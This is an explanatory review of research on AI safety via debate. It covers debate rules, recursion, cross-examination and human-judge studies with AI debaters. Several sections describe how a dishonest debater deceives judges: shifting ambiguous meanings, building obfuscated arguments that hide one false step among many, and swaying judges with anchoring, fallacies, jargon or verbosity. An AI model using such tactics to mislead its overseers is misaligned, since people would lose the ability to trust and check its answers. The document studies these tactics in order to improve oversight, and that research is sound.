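In the early debates, the dishonest debater could usually avoid committing to a position. In one about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges found it hard to remember which questions and objections the debaters had dealt with. Both sides tended to repeat the most appealing part of their case in slightly different words instead of narrowing the disagreement.

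The dishonest debater could also take control of the framing by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, then making claims that were each true but supported the wrong answer. The honest debater did worse when they could only attack this framework than when they built their own case.

None of these tactics requires an unusual number of claims. A judge can lose track of a debate with only a handful of points if the debaters don't have to finish one before starting the next. Careful reading isn't enough either. In a podcast interview, Filan (2021) asked Barnes whether the problem was just that people struggle to follow arguments. Barnes thought it was more fundamental. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, even a judge who reads perfectly can only guess which accusation to look into if they know nothing about the field.

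### Two to four claims, then one

The rules that the team settled on in 2019 had both sides write at the same time, so that neither could set the framework first. They capped almost everything a debater wrote:

| Part of a round | Limit on number | Limit on length |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 2 to 4 claims | 250 characters, including the statement it supports |
| Objections to the other side's argument | None | 250 characters in total |
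| Cross-examination | One question in place of an argument | 200 characters for the question, 200 for the answer |

After reading an objection, a debater either concedes it, which makes it part of their argument, or challenges it. The next round is about only one challenged objection. One debater defends the original claim, the other defends the objection, and both write new arguments of two to four claims. This process, called recursion, continues until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds. The judge then decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

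Extra claims are riskier in a recursive debate than in policy debate, where a debater can abandon failed arguments and win on the rest. In a recursive debate, a debater with three true claims and one false one can lose everything on the false one, so each additional doubtful claim gives the opponent another target. Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that one debater never lies or misleads. A judge who catches a debater lying can therefore decide the debate without comparing the two full cases.

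The claim budget applies to each argument, not to the whole case. Suppose each of Alice's four claims rests on four more, and each of those on another four. Her full case contains 84 claims, but the judge sees only 12 of them in a three-round debate. The judge has to trust that Bob steered the debate towards the weakest part of the case.

Objections had no such budget, and the rules gave a losing debater a reason to raise weak ones. If all the objections in a round had been conceded, the judge was supposed to assume that each would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this instruction was not quite right. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising even a weak objection, as long as its chance of success is above 10%.

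### Paying to choose where to narrow

The 2019 rules let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, as a deliberately harsh test. Under the seemingly fairer rule of choosing at random between the two debaters' preferences, a dishonest debater could return to the same pointless question every time their turn came up, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a remedy called a recursion payment. A debater who wants to choose gives up a small part of their score. If both are willing to do this, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

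Suppose a debater gains ten points for a win and loses one for each choice. If Bob knows where Alice's mistake is, he can reach it in three choices, win and finish with seven points. If Alice attacks a case that contains no mistake, she loses a point with each choice and never finds anything to win with. As Barnes explained to Filan, the judge no longer has to guess where to look, because the debaters reveal what they know by where they are willing to give up points. The deduction also discourages a debater from dragging the debate into a draw, which would be nearly as bad as a dishonest win if it happened every time.

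Two other fixes dealt with claims that are not simply false. One was for true claims with misleading implications. Each round included the question of which answer was better given everything said in that round, so the honest debater could attack the step from the claims to the conclusion.

To handle uncertain claims, Barnes and Christiano scored debaters on the probabilities they stated instead of picking a winner. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater looks better 98% of the time. But under a logarithmic score, they get about 0.02 points more than the honest debater when the claim is true and 5.3 fewer when it is false, which averages to a loss of about 0.09.

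### Why short arguments made ambiguity worse

A debater with 250 characters has to choose between making a claim and defining its terms. Barnes and colleagues found that ambiguity became a serious problem once they introduced recursion, because each round takes a claim out of context. They did not compare different length limits, so the point about length rests on what they saw in their own debates.

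The dishonest debater used the ambiguity by claiming both X and that X implied their answer, wording X so that it had one meaning that was true but implied nothing useful and another that implied the answer but was false. Whichever claim the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one said they had intended the meaning that made that claim true. A judge can't simply penalize vague wording, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be vague too.

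Barnes told Filan that one early idea was to make debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. The list would have been impossibly long, especially with an opponent looking for questions it did not cover.

Cross-examination commits debaters to their statements in much the same way, without the list. With AI debaters, the system running the debate can save a copy of a debater as it writes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. In school and college debate, a person under cross-examination remembers everything said so far and can shape an answer to fit. The saved copy has no record of which part of its argument was later attacked, so it can't shape its answer around the attack. The questioning happens outside the main debate. The opponent can ask around ten copies the same question and choose which answer to show, so the judge reads only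 that exchange.

People cannot be copied, so the team used two substitutes for copying. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters could go back to the original statement, settle what it meant and replay the debate from there. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer.

### The ice cube under these rules

Suppose the cube contains 92 grams of ice and a bubble of air that weighs almost nothing. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the cube displaces 92 cubic centimetres. When the ice melts, it becomes 92 grams of water, which takes up exactly that space. The water level therefore stays the same, which is the answer Bob defends.

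Alice says the level rises. Her argument, adapted from one in the OpenAI debates, has three claims and fits easily into 250 characters:

1. When the air escapes, the ice sinks lower.
2. Its displacement therefore increases.
3. When displacement increases, the water rises.

Suppose 77 cubic centimetres of ice and 15 of air are below the waterline at first. When the air escapes and water takes its place, the ice sinks until 92 cubic centimetres of it are below the waterline. The displacement of the ice alone rises from 77 to 92, while the combined displacement of ice and air stays at 92.

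Claim 2 is true if "its displacement" means the displacement of the ice alone, and claim 3 is true if it includes the air. No single meaning makes both true. But if Bob attacks claim 2, Alice can say she meant the ice, and if he attacks claim 3, she can say she meant everything under the surface. Either way, the final round is about one claim that seems reasonable. Bob could try to explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably in so little space.

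With cross-examination, Bob first asks a copy of Alice, saved just after she wrote the argument, whether "its displacement" includes the air below the waterline. If the copy answers no, he attacks claim 3, because the extra 15 cubic centimetres of ice only replace 15 of air. If it answers yes, he attacks claim 2, because the total has not changed. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

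Alice can challenge Bob's objection, and under the later rules Bob can pay to make it the subject of the next round. The judge then has to compare 77 plus 15 with 92, which doesn't require knowing why ice floats. Alice's copy might refuse to answer or insist that neither meaning is right. The team hoped Bob could then rephrase the question and, if necessary, show the judge the evasive replies.

### How well did the rules work?

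By August 2020, the team was confident enough to invite outsiders to try to break the system. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The judges were crowd workers who saw the final round and had five minutes to decide. According to Barnes and Christiano, a worker qualified as a judge by answering all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and getting at least one easy physics question wrong. These requirements excluded careless workers and those who could solve the puzzles alone.

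Neither write-up reports how often judges picked the correct answer under any version of the rules; the 90% figure was a target. The researchers concluded that free-text debate failed, that short arguments encouraged ambiguity and that cross-examination helped. They based all three conclusions on their own observation of debates they ran and often took part in. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a larger class of problems than the 2018 proposal could, but the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

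Observation is better evidence that the rules failed than that the repairs worked. If a dishonest tactic keeps working against people who know about it, the rules have a flaw, regardless of the tactic's exact success rate. But a repair may seem to work only because nobody has yet found the next tactic. The team also changed several rules together, so nobody can tell what effect the limit of two to four claims had. A version with the same recursion and cross-examination but ten claims per argument would have been a useful comparison.

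### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

All of these rules assume that the honest debater knows where the other side's mistake is. In 2019, Barnes found that this assumption could fail when he argued both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side knew that, without friction, the jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was mistaken but could not say which step was wrong.

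Barnes and Christiano called such a case an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither can find it. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number has factors without revealing them, but finding the factors of a number this size is extremely hard.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. She picks a number X and makes two claims, that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. She chooses X so that a factor seems about equally likely on either side. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but not which. If he could always tell whether there was a factor below X, he could find the smaller factor by repeating the test with new values of X, halving the range about a thousand times. Identifying which claim is false is therefore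 about as hard as factoring the number.

Bob can present a proof that the quick test works. Alice can then reply, as Bob did, that the proof contains a mistake somewhere but she does not know where. Barnes and Christiano did not think this reply would work. The proof is short compared with a search for the factors, so if Alice can't find a mistake, there probably isn't one. They worried more about arguments in which the honest and dishonest cases look alike.

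### How to build one, two claims at a time

They also described a strategy for the dishonest debater, which is to look for a statement that is relevant to the answer and about 50% likely to be true, then claim both that it is true and that it implies the answer.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, know from measurements that a dam is unsafe, but neither knows whether the clay beneath it is watertight. Alice claims that the clay is watertight, and that if the clay is watertight, the dam is safe. Her second claim is false if the clay is watertight, and her first is false if it isn't. (In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so exactly one claim is false either way.) Bob knows that one of the claims is false, but he can do no better than toss a coin to pick which.

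Whichever claim Bob attacks, Alice defends it with another statement that neither of them can settle. Each round doubles the number of steps in her full argument. After seven rounds it has 128 steps, and only one is false. Bob has less than a 1% chance of reaching it, because he has to guess correctly seven times in a row, so the final claim the judge sees will almost certainly be true.

Alice makes only two claims in each argument, the fewest the rules allow, so a budget of two to four claims doesn't stop her. She hides the flaw among the many steps of the whole argument, most of which nobody writes out.

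### Why the judge cannot just distrust long arguments

Barnes and Christiano drew obfuscated arguments for several of their physics puzzles as trees, with each claim branching into the claims that supported it. They saw no way to find the flaw except by going through every claim. For comparison, they began to draw honest arguments the same way. Two of these already had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree drawn. Another had more than 20, and only one of its branches had reached a step simple enough to judge.

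A rule against long arguments would therefore exclude honest ones too. An expert may reach the right answer quickly through experience and intuition, but a layperson cannot check that intuition, so the expert has to replace it with many small steps. An error in any of them could make the whole argument fail. In the honest trees, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. An argument that depends on 30 independent steps has a 74% chance of being sound if each step is 99% likely to be correct, but only a 29% chance if each is 96% likely.

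Checking steps at random does not help much either. If one step in 100 is wrong, a judge who checks five has a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to check 90 to have a 90% chance. Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident that the argument is sound, checks five steps and finds no error. A sound argument would always pass this check, but one with a single wrong step would pass 95% of the time, so the judge's confidence rises only to 51%.

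Random checks work much better on an argument that fails only if many of its steps are wrong. If ten of 100 steps are wrong, checking five at random finds at least one wrong step 42% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is robust in this way, or small enough for random checks to find a single flaw.

### Why cross-examination does not solve it

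Cross-examination catches a debater who means different things at different times. In the dam example, Alice means the same thing by "watertight" throughout, so her copies will all give the same answer. Bob also cannot get a copy to reveal which of her claims is false, because Alice does not know. Recursion payments do not help either, because they reward a debater for knowing where the mistake is, and Bob would have to pay while only guessing.

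He could instead ask the judge to consider whether Alice's argument is of this suspicious kind. A reader suggested this in the comments on the 2020 write-up. Barnes agreed that it was the obvious next step, but expected the honest debater's reasons to be hard to defend in a debate. A physicist may feel that an argument about forces is needlessly messy when one about energy would be simpler, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems. Alice can say that her experience suggests the opposite, and the judge doesn't have the experience to tell who is right.

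The evidence that obfuscated arguments would defeat AI debate is weaker than their later reputation might suggest. When asked in the same comments whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the example arguments, Barnes replied "Not systematically". In the interview with Filan, Barnes said the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the tactic works. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could generally produce them. They thought the tactic would be harder to spot in quantum physics than in mechanics, where a layperson might at least sense that something was off. The logical example proves that such arguments exist, but not that AI systems would find them easy to produce or that equally capable opponents would fail to see through them.

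Researchers have nevertheless treated the problem as central ever since. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* restates it formally. In its model, a single wrong answer that neither debater can locate forces the honest debater to check every step, which removes the saving that recursion was meant to provide. Buhl and colleagues call obfuscated arguments the main way their safety case's claim about the debate rules could fail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still listed the problem as an active research area.

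More recent work mostly tries to limit the arguments a debater may use. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced prover-estimator debate, which handles questions that debaters can break into parts without making the answer depend on every part. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fails this condition. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 research papers support it, and Alice says that exactly 50 do. If she is wrong about even one of them, she no longer has a majority, so Bob would have to check all 50.

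## Human judges in debates with fixed word limits

OpenAI's researchers capped the number of claims but did not report how often their judges were right. Later researchers measured accuracy, but they limited words, quotations or rounds and let debaters make as many claims as they could fit in. Their results show how well people judge short debates, and give some indirect evidence on whether the length matters.

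### Arguments that did not help

The early studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them old science-fiction stories. On the hard questions, people who read the whole text agree on the answer, but most people who skim it for 45 seconds get it wrong.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested whether arguments help people who have only a few minutes with a story. For each question, they already had one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. They hired ten freelance writers to add one reply to each argument, which ended the debate. Every argument and reply came with short extracts from the story.

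The 16 judges, the better half of a larger group, had up to five minutes per decision and could look at the story itself. They saw either the extracts alone or the extracts with the arguments. After the opening arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time with the extracts alone and 72.8% with the arguments as well. After the replies, they were right 74.8% of the time with the extracts alone and 72.2% with the arguments. Neither difference was statistically significant. Arguments still had no significant effect when a new scoring rule encouraged judges to answer only if they were at least 75% sure. An earlier study with no replies had found that the extracts helped and the arguments didn't.

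This is weak evidence against AI debate, because the judges could check the story themselves and needed the debaters less. The writers also knew that nobody would challenge their replies.

### When the judge cannot read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed both of these conditions. Only the debaters could read the story, and the judge could always ask for another round, though each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. Software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew the wording was exact.

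Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. They were right in 74% of 96 consultancies, where a single expert argued for either the right or the wrong answer and had twice as much space per turn as a debater. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer won 40% of the time. Judges probably could not have scored 100% in the debates, because the debaters thought some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at 92.5%, which is 8.5 points above the debate result.

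The judges did better in debates than in consultancies, despite seeing less evidence. A consultant quoted about 402 characters of new material per round, while two debaters together quoted 362. Consultancies lasted four rounds on average and debates 2.7. By the end, the judge had seen 5.8% of the story in a consultancy and 3.5% in a debate. Judges decided when to stop, so the consultancies that ran longest may have been the hardest. But a dishonest consultant could withhold the one passage that would have ruined the case. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get such evidence from the consultant.

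Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, an OpenAI model, as the debater and as the consultant. Judges were right 78% of the time in its debates and 80% in its consultancies, no real difference. In debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. It used only about a quarter of the space available for quotations, so the limit was not the reason some evidence never reached the judge.

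Obfuscated arguments, which had worried OpenAI's researchers, were not a significant problem here. This is only mildly reassuring, because a few well-chosen quotations could settle most of these questions. But an argument about physics or software may depend on dozens of steps that no quotation can confirm.

### AI debaters with 150 words per turn

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a later OpenAI model, each wrote three arguments of at most 150 words, so the judge read no more than 900 words. In each round, both copies wrote at the same time. The model produced 16 drafts of every argument, and a second AI system, which could not see the story, picked the one it rated most persuasive.

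Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges, trained them and kept 21. In the main experiment, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two possible answers. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than judges who just read the transcript.

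Picking the most persuasive draft is a mild version of training debaters on a judge's verdicts. In tests with AI judges, it made debate verdicts more accurate because it helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one, but it made verdicts in consultancies less accurate. The debate result is encouraging, but choosing among 16 or 32 drafts exploits a judge's weaknesses far less than a long training run would. The word limit also kept debaters from winning easily by writing more.

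### Checking quotations

In these debates, software searched the story for each quotation, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. Judges saw exact matches in green and all other quotations in yellow. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Thirteen of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

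In tests, an AI judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue. This suggests that the quotations mattered and that the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because people find them more natural to read.

Checking quotations shows the judge which claims have some support in the text, though it does not limit how many claims a debater makes. If a debater makes ten claims and backs two of them with green quotations, the judge can see that the other eight lack such support. But the software cannot tell whether a quotation is relevant or taken out of context, and dishonest consultants often quoted accurately while avoiding the passages that would have proved them wrong. The method also needs a text that both sides accept as true. A dispute about whether a new program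 is safe has no such text, though a debater might be able to run a test in front of the judge instead.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Both teams read the debates that judges got wrong and noted the causes. Michael and colleagues had about two dozen such debates, and Khan and colleagues had roughly 60. A mistake could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the mistake | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
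|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | – |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 26% |
| Debate was confusing even for an attentive judge | 4% | 9% |

Few judges went wrong because the debate was confusing, so the amount of material seems to have been manageable. But neither team had a category for judges who were impressed by the number of claims. The researchers may have recorded any such cases as missed arguments or false intuitions.

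A tight word limit could contribute to the most common mistake. A short paragraph and one quotation take about 100 words, according to an estimate in the AI debaters' instructions, so a debater who picks the wrong quotation has little room for a second. But the AI debaters also wasted space by repeating quotations from earlier rounds, so a higher limit might just have led to more repetition.

Some judges stopped after one round, before either side could expose the other's mistakes. Others stopped immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both cases. This would be easy to adopt, and would matter even more against a debater who opens with a long list of claims.

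### Questions on which judges already have beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who had beliefs about the topic before the debate, unlike judges of debates about obscure science-fiction stories. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten subjects such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Participants chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate about it and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. Each had three turns and was told to keep each one within 100 words.

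In one pair of statements about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had paid for research into them and then lost interest because they were not viable. The debater with the true statement mentioned that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judge had no checked quotations to show which debater was inventing facts, and could not look anything up.

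The project had 507 participants, but the main result comes from the 92 who answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with nineteen switching to the true statement and four to the false one. The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

Participants in two other parts of the project also read a debate before discussing it with others. Among the 324 people in all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This result is much harder to attribute to chance and is probably a better estimate of the effect's size.

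Among 80 people who questioned a single AI consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group's final accuracy was about nine points higher, but with groups this small, that gap could be due to chance.

Debate only partly corrected mistaken beliefs. Participants who started with the wrong general idea, for example that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, went from 20% to 44% correct. Those who started with the right idea went from 62% to 70%.

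*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of prior beliefs, used claims about COVID-19 and climate change and compared judges with mainstream views to sceptics. People are likely to have firmer opinions on these subjects than on exascale computing, another of the ten subjects in the 2026 study. According to Carro and colleagues, the human judges in the 2025 study started out more accurate and gained less from debate. They may have had less to learn or held their views more firmly, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

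### Panels of judges

To see whether several judges would be more reliable than one, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes after the fact. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

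Most of the rise from 45.8% to 65.3% comes from the debate, since both figures already include the benefit of voting. Voting itself contributed less. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 63% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Weighting votes by confidence changed the result in only two of the 72 groups, so it is too early to say that it helps.

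Khan and colleagues found a larger benefit. When they combined up to six verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. However, each judge read a newly generated debate, so combining verdicts could have made up for an honest debater's bad choice of quotation in one debate as well as for an inattentive judge. Khan and colleagues could not tell which mattered more.

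Unlike voting, discussion did not improve accuracy. In another part of the 2026 study, participants discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes. They became more confident, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Panels of copies of one AI model did slightly worse after discussion, partly because minority members tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. A panel should probably vote before, or instead of, discussing the debate.

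Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from judge to judge, but amplifies those that most judges share. If a dozen weak claims mislead 60% of judges, a majority vote of three judges will be wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of seven 71% of the time. Panels are a poor defence against large numbers of claims if these mislead most judges in the same way. They could still help if only a minority of judges are susceptible, particularly if developers choose judges who are unlikely to share weaknesses.

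### What did the word limits contribute?

The main 2024 experiment and the 2026 experiment used debates of similar length. Both had three rounds, and in the 2024 study Khan and colleagues asked debaters for about 100 words per argument and accepted 70 to 150. Individual judges were right 88% of the time in the 2024 experiment and about 59% in the 2026 one, so keeping debates short is not enough to make judges accurate. Checked quotations, trained judges and an absence of prior beliefs could all help explain the higher accuracy in 2024.

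The best evidence on length itself comes from a preliminary experiment by Khan and colleagues. Human judges read debates on one set of 32 questions, some with arguments of 80 to 110 words and others with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Debaters in four earlier experiments had no enforced word limit. Across these experiments and the later ones with the same family of AI debaters, accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92%. Human judges seem to have done about equally well with short, long and unlimited arguments.

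This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The experiments used different questions and slightly different debaters, so comparing them is risky. The direct comparison of short and long arguments had 578 verdicts, some of them on consultancies. If about a quarter were on short debates and a quarter on long ones, a gap of up to seven points could easily be due to chance. The debaters without a limit had also not trained against human judges, so they could not learn whether flooding people with claims would work.

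Khan and colleagues introduced the limit for other reasons. They wanted to give judges the same amount of text in debates and consultancies, and their AI judges had a verbosity bias. When they told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo as the judge favoured the longer arguments, even when these were worse. They did not report a similar test on people, but nine of the 16 judges they surveyed found longer debate arguments easier to judge, and six saw no difference. Longer arguments may give people context they need, especially when they have not read the story.

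A word limit also leaves room for many claims. The chatbots that had to write short messages in the 2026 persuasion experiments used about 30 words per claim. At that rate, three arguments of 150 words could hold 15 claims, and three of 100 words could hold ten. The 2024 study encouraged debaters to make more claims by telling them that the judge would give points for new arguments and deduct points for repetition. It also allowed new arguments in the last round, which policy debate does not.

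These researchers measured words and quotations, not claims. They gave both sides of a debate the same limit, so an honest debater could always write as much as a dishonest one. To find out whether judges reward the side that presents more, researchers would have to give one side a longer case, as a 2026 experiment with detective stories did.

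## The 2026 detective-story experiment: giving one side a longer case with an extra reason

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, lengthened only one side's case in an AI debate. The judges were people and the questions had known answers, so the experiment tests claim volume more directly than those with equal word limits. The result is still tentative because few judges saw the longer version and it also contained extra reasons.

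### Four mysteries and 68 dialogues

The debates concerned four short detective stories from a puzzle website, about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused a "rival", the innocent suspect whom the website's readers suspected most. The judges saw only the debate. Each side had three turns, in which it described the events without accusing anyone, then argued that its suspect was guilty, then rebutted the other side's accusation. The debaters were told they could interpret the facts differently but not invent any.

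Liu and colleagues had an AI model write one baseline dialogue for each of the four stories. To make each altered dialogue, the model rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways, each meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. It wrote two versions of each kind of rewrite for the side accusing the culprit and two for the side accusing the rival. Each story therefore had one baseline dialogue and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 dialogues.

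The researchers altered the right side as often as the wrong one, so a judge who always chose the altered side would be right half the time. The main question was therefore how often judges chose the altered side, whether or not it was right.

Each participant judged one dialogue for $4.50, plus $0.50 for a correct answer. The researchers excluded two people who failed a question about the story and 29 who read implausibly fast. That left 369 judges, 72 of whom read a baseline dialogue.

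### What the longer version added

The AI model followed a sentence-by-sentence plan. A baseline argument had three sentences, which stated the accusation, gave some facts and explained why they pointed to the suspect. The longer version added two sentences, which gave more facts and explained why they mattered. The rebuttal grew from five sentences to seven in the same way, adding a second reason to think the other side's suspect was innocent. Together, the argument and rebuttal went from eight sentences to twelve and from two reasons to four.

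The longer case also contained more reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether length or the number of reasons influenced the judges. The researchers called this manipulation "verbosity", but the added reasons were relevant, so judges who favoured the longer case were not necessarily showing verbosity bias.

In the necklace story, Fiona Duncan steals a necklace from a bedroom during a dinner party, and the rival suspect is Colonel Barrow. The main reason to suspect him was that he had gone to the restroom near the bedroom. The extra reason was that he could have hidden the necklace in his clothes. One judge who read a longer case against him found it more persuasive because of "the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets". This judge was wrong, but was responding to the content of the extra reason and not just to the length of the case.

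To separate the effect of length from that of the extra reason, researchers could give some judges the original reasons in twelve sentences and others four reasons in eight. A word limit would be the natural remedy if only the longer version swayed judges, while a claim budget would make more sense if only the version with the extra reason did.

### An average shift of 8.6 points

The first speaker won 66.9% of judges when Liu and colleagues altered the first speaker's case, and 49.7% when they altered the second speaker's. The reported shift of 8.6 percentage points is half of this gap. It is the average movement towards the side whose case they altered.

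| Manipulation | What the altered side did | Shift towards it (points) | 95% interval | *p* after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early point | 9.2 | -2.4 to 20.4 | .315 |
| Fallacy | Relied on a logical fallacy, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | -3.9 to 18.0 | .401 |
| Jargon | Used legal or technical language | 7.2 | -3.9 to 17.8 | .401 |
| Verbosity | Gave a longer case with extra reasons | 11.1 | -0.8 to 22.3 | .209 |
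| All four together | – | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 | .002 (no correction) |

The pooled result is good evidence that this set of manipulations can move human verdicts, but it does not establish that a longer case alone would do so. Only 72 people judged the verbosity dialogues, 36 with the first speaker's case lengthened and 36 with the second speaker's. The shift of 11.1 points amounts to a difference of about eight judges between the two groups. Before correction for testing four manipulations, the *p*-value was .052, just above the usual threshold of .05.

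This is also poor evidence that length and extra reasons have no effect, since the interval includes shifts of more than 20 points. By a rough calculation, detecting a shift of 11.1 points four times out of five would take about 70 judges per group, even without the correction. The table also doesn't show that verbosity works best, because a test found no significant difference between the four manipulations (*p* = .956). The pooled shift of 8.6 points is therefore probably a better estimate for verbosity than 11.1.

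The baseline makes the average effect harder to interpret. When neither case was altered, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker. Altering the second speaker's case reduced this by 21 points, but altering the first speaker's case did not increase it. Perhaps only the second speaker benefited, but with 72 baseline judges, the lack of a gain for the first could also be due to chance.

### Should the extra reasons have counted?

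In the statistical model, the longer case multiplied the odds that a judge would choose a side by about 1.6. The researchers' AI model found two reasons to suspect and two reasons to clear every suspect it was given, guilty or innocent, so judges could learn who did it only from the content of an extra reason, not from its existence. Their response to the longer case would have been reasonable if extra reasons had been 1.6 times as likely to be available to the side that was right.

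Most judges probably did not know this. Developers could tell them that either side can always find another reason.

These judges also had trouble without any manipulation. The published percentages imply that 37 of the 72 baseline judges (51%) chose the real culprit, far below the accuracy of judges in the earlier experiments with checked quotations. Readers of the full stories on the website voted the culprit guilty more often than the rival in all four cases, so the stories did contain useful clues. People who are close to guessing may be easier to sway, so the shift could be smaller among judges who can follow the evidence.

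The debates were also short, at roughly 600 to 800 words each, as implied by the minimum time judges had to spend on each turn. A few extra sentences at that length are unlikely to overload anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a debater makes a dozen more claims than the opponent can answer.

### Which judges resisted?

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. The 88 who correctly identified the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, while the other judges who read an altered dialogue had chosen it 63% of the time.

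These results do not establish that spotting a manipulation protects people from it. Judges gave their verdict before reporting any bias, and people may be readier to find fault with the side they have just rejected. *Diverging Decisions*, an article on jury verdict procedures, describes a similar problem in mock jurors, who recognise evidence better when it fits the verdict they prefer. Of the judges who read a baseline dialogue, to which the researchers had added no bias, 49% still reported some. Judges who identified the altered side were also no more accurate than the others (52% against 51%), and discounting a case because it looks manipulative is a mistake when that case is right.

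Verbosity was the easiest manipulation to recognise, but only 15 of 72 judges named both the side and the technique. Judges who said they had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than the others, and those who felt most confident were right less than half the time.

A more promising difference appeared in the explanations that 242 judges wrote in English. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of this difference came from the necklace story, where the best clue was that Fiona's pointed heels could have dented the bedroom carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. The pattern reversed in the quarterback story, where 63% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 76% of the others. Only three judges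 across the other two stories relied mainly on physical evidence.

Paying attention to physical evidence therefore helps when the answer depends on that evidence. But it did not protect judges from manipulation, since those who relied on physical evidence still chose the altered side 69% of the time.

### Is it better to speak first or last?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the baseline dialogues the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. This order effect is larger than the effect of any of the four manipulations, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

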